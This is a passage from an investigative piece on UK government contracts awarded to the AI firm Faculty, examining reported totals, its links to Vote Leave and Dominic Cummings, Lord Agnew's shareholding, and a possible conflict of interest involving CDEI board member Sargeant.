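The first total can't be right. The New World's *AI firm hired by Vote Leave wins seven government contracts* repeats it, but also lists a £250,000 contract to review the adoption of AI across government. That contract and the business department's £264,000 contract from March alone add up to more than £500,000.

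The July figure also looks too low. The four pandemic and AI Lab contracts in the table total £3.9 million, and the business department awarded Faculty another £120,000 in June, according to Contracts Finder. Reporters may well have missed the two AI Lab contracts, together worth nearly £3.3 million, because the notices were not yet public.

Faculty has continued to win work through framework agreements. In January 2026, the housing ministry's successor awarded it a £4.5 million call-off contract to support AI pilots (Contracts Finder, 2026).

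### Political links

The lack of competition attracted more suspicion because of Faculty's political connections. In 2016 the company had worked for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, which paid it £114,000. Dominic Cummings ran the campaign and later became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in Downing Street. Cummings recruited Ben Warner, a data scientist at Faculty and the brother of its chief executive, to work there. Cummings's private company also paid Faculty almost £260,000 over two years, and The Week reported that neither side would explain why.

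Both Warners attended meetings of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers on the pandemic. Faculty said Marc Warner went to one meeting, as an observer for NHSX, to understand what data the group needed. The company also said it followed procurement rules and good practice on conflicts of interest.

These links don't show that Cummings or Ben Warner obtained a contract for Faculty, but they made direct purchases from the company harder to defend. If several companies had bid and independent officials had scored the bids, the government could have cited the scores to defend its choice.

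Theodore Agnew, a minister in the House of Lords, held £90,000 of Faculty shares while overseeing the Government Digital Service, which worked with two other public bodies on the £250,000 AI review, according to The New World. A government spokesperson replied that he had followed "appropriate procedures" by declaring the shares in the House of Lords register. In September 2020 Agnew moved the shares into a blind trust, which removed his control over them but left him entitled to the returns.

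The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported on pandemic contracts that November. Where it looked at potential conflicts involving ministers, it found that they had declared their interests properly and found no evidence that they had taken part in procurement decisions. This supports Agnew, as a minister, but does not cover Cummings, who was an adviser, or Sargeant, who sat on an advisory board.

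### Sargeant and the CDEI contract

In July 2020 The Guardian reported that the CDEI had hired Faculty while a Faculty executive sat on the CDEI's board. Faculty replied that the executive had recused himself from the decision. The executive was almost certainly Sargeant, the only board member known to have worked at Faculty.

The November 2018 announcement of the board, which WiredGov reproduced, listed Sargeant as chief commercial officer of ASI Data Science. The government therefore knew when it appointed him that he sold AI services, and it should have expected a conflict of this kind.

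The contract was for research comparing ways to find and reduce bias in algorithms, particularly in recruitment and financial services. The tender opened on 28 September 2019 and closed on 25 October, with work due to start a month later (Contracts Finder, 2019). But the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which bought the research for the CDEI, did not conclude the contract until 19 March 2020. TED's *Technical Analysis and Comparison of Approaches to Bias Identification and Mitigation* (2020) records four bids and a price of £125,000.

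Faculty won this contract against three other bidders, which makes the award less open to criticism than most of the pandemic work. Competition did not remove the conflict of interest, because it still mattered who scored the bids. Price carried 30% of the marks, and the other 70% went to methodology, skills, understanding of the sector and data protection, all of which required judgement.

If Sargeant withdrew as Faculty said, he did not vote or argue for his own company when the decision was made. Recusal at that stage would not have affected what happened earlier. Bias in algorithms was one of the CDEI's first projects, and a board member could have learned what the Centre wanted before the tender opened, or helped to shape the request. Recusal also would not stop colleagues from thinking well of a bid because they knew and liked one of the bidder's executives. There is no evidence that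 any of this happened. To rule it out, one would need to know when Sargeant withdrew, who wrote the specification and who marked the bids.

The board's public records don't resolve those questions. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's minutes for 12 December 2019, after the bids were in but before the award, list Sargeant as present and record "no declared interests". The lack of a declaration isn't necessarily a lapse, because the board may not have discussed the tender that day, and members may have declared only interests that were new or relevant to the agenda. Officials could also have chosen the supplier without involving the board, in which case he would have had little to withdraw from.

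The page for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's register of interests, *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020), gives its first publication date as 1 May 2020, six weeks after Faculty got the contract. Members may have declared their interests privately before then, but the public could not check them in the register while the department was choosing between the four bids. The version still online dates from November 2022 and covers a later board, without Sargeant.

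Faculty's research was also meant to inform the recommendations of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to government, so the conflict did not necessarily end with the award. In May 2021 Sargeant attended a meeting at which the board welcomed the government's draft response to the CDEI's reviews, including the one on algorithmic bias. The minutes record no new interests, but his connection with Faculty was not new by then. Welcoming a response also poses much less of a conflict than approving an invoice would. Still, withdrawing from the choice of supplier would not by itself have kept him out of later discussions of work that his company had helped to produce.
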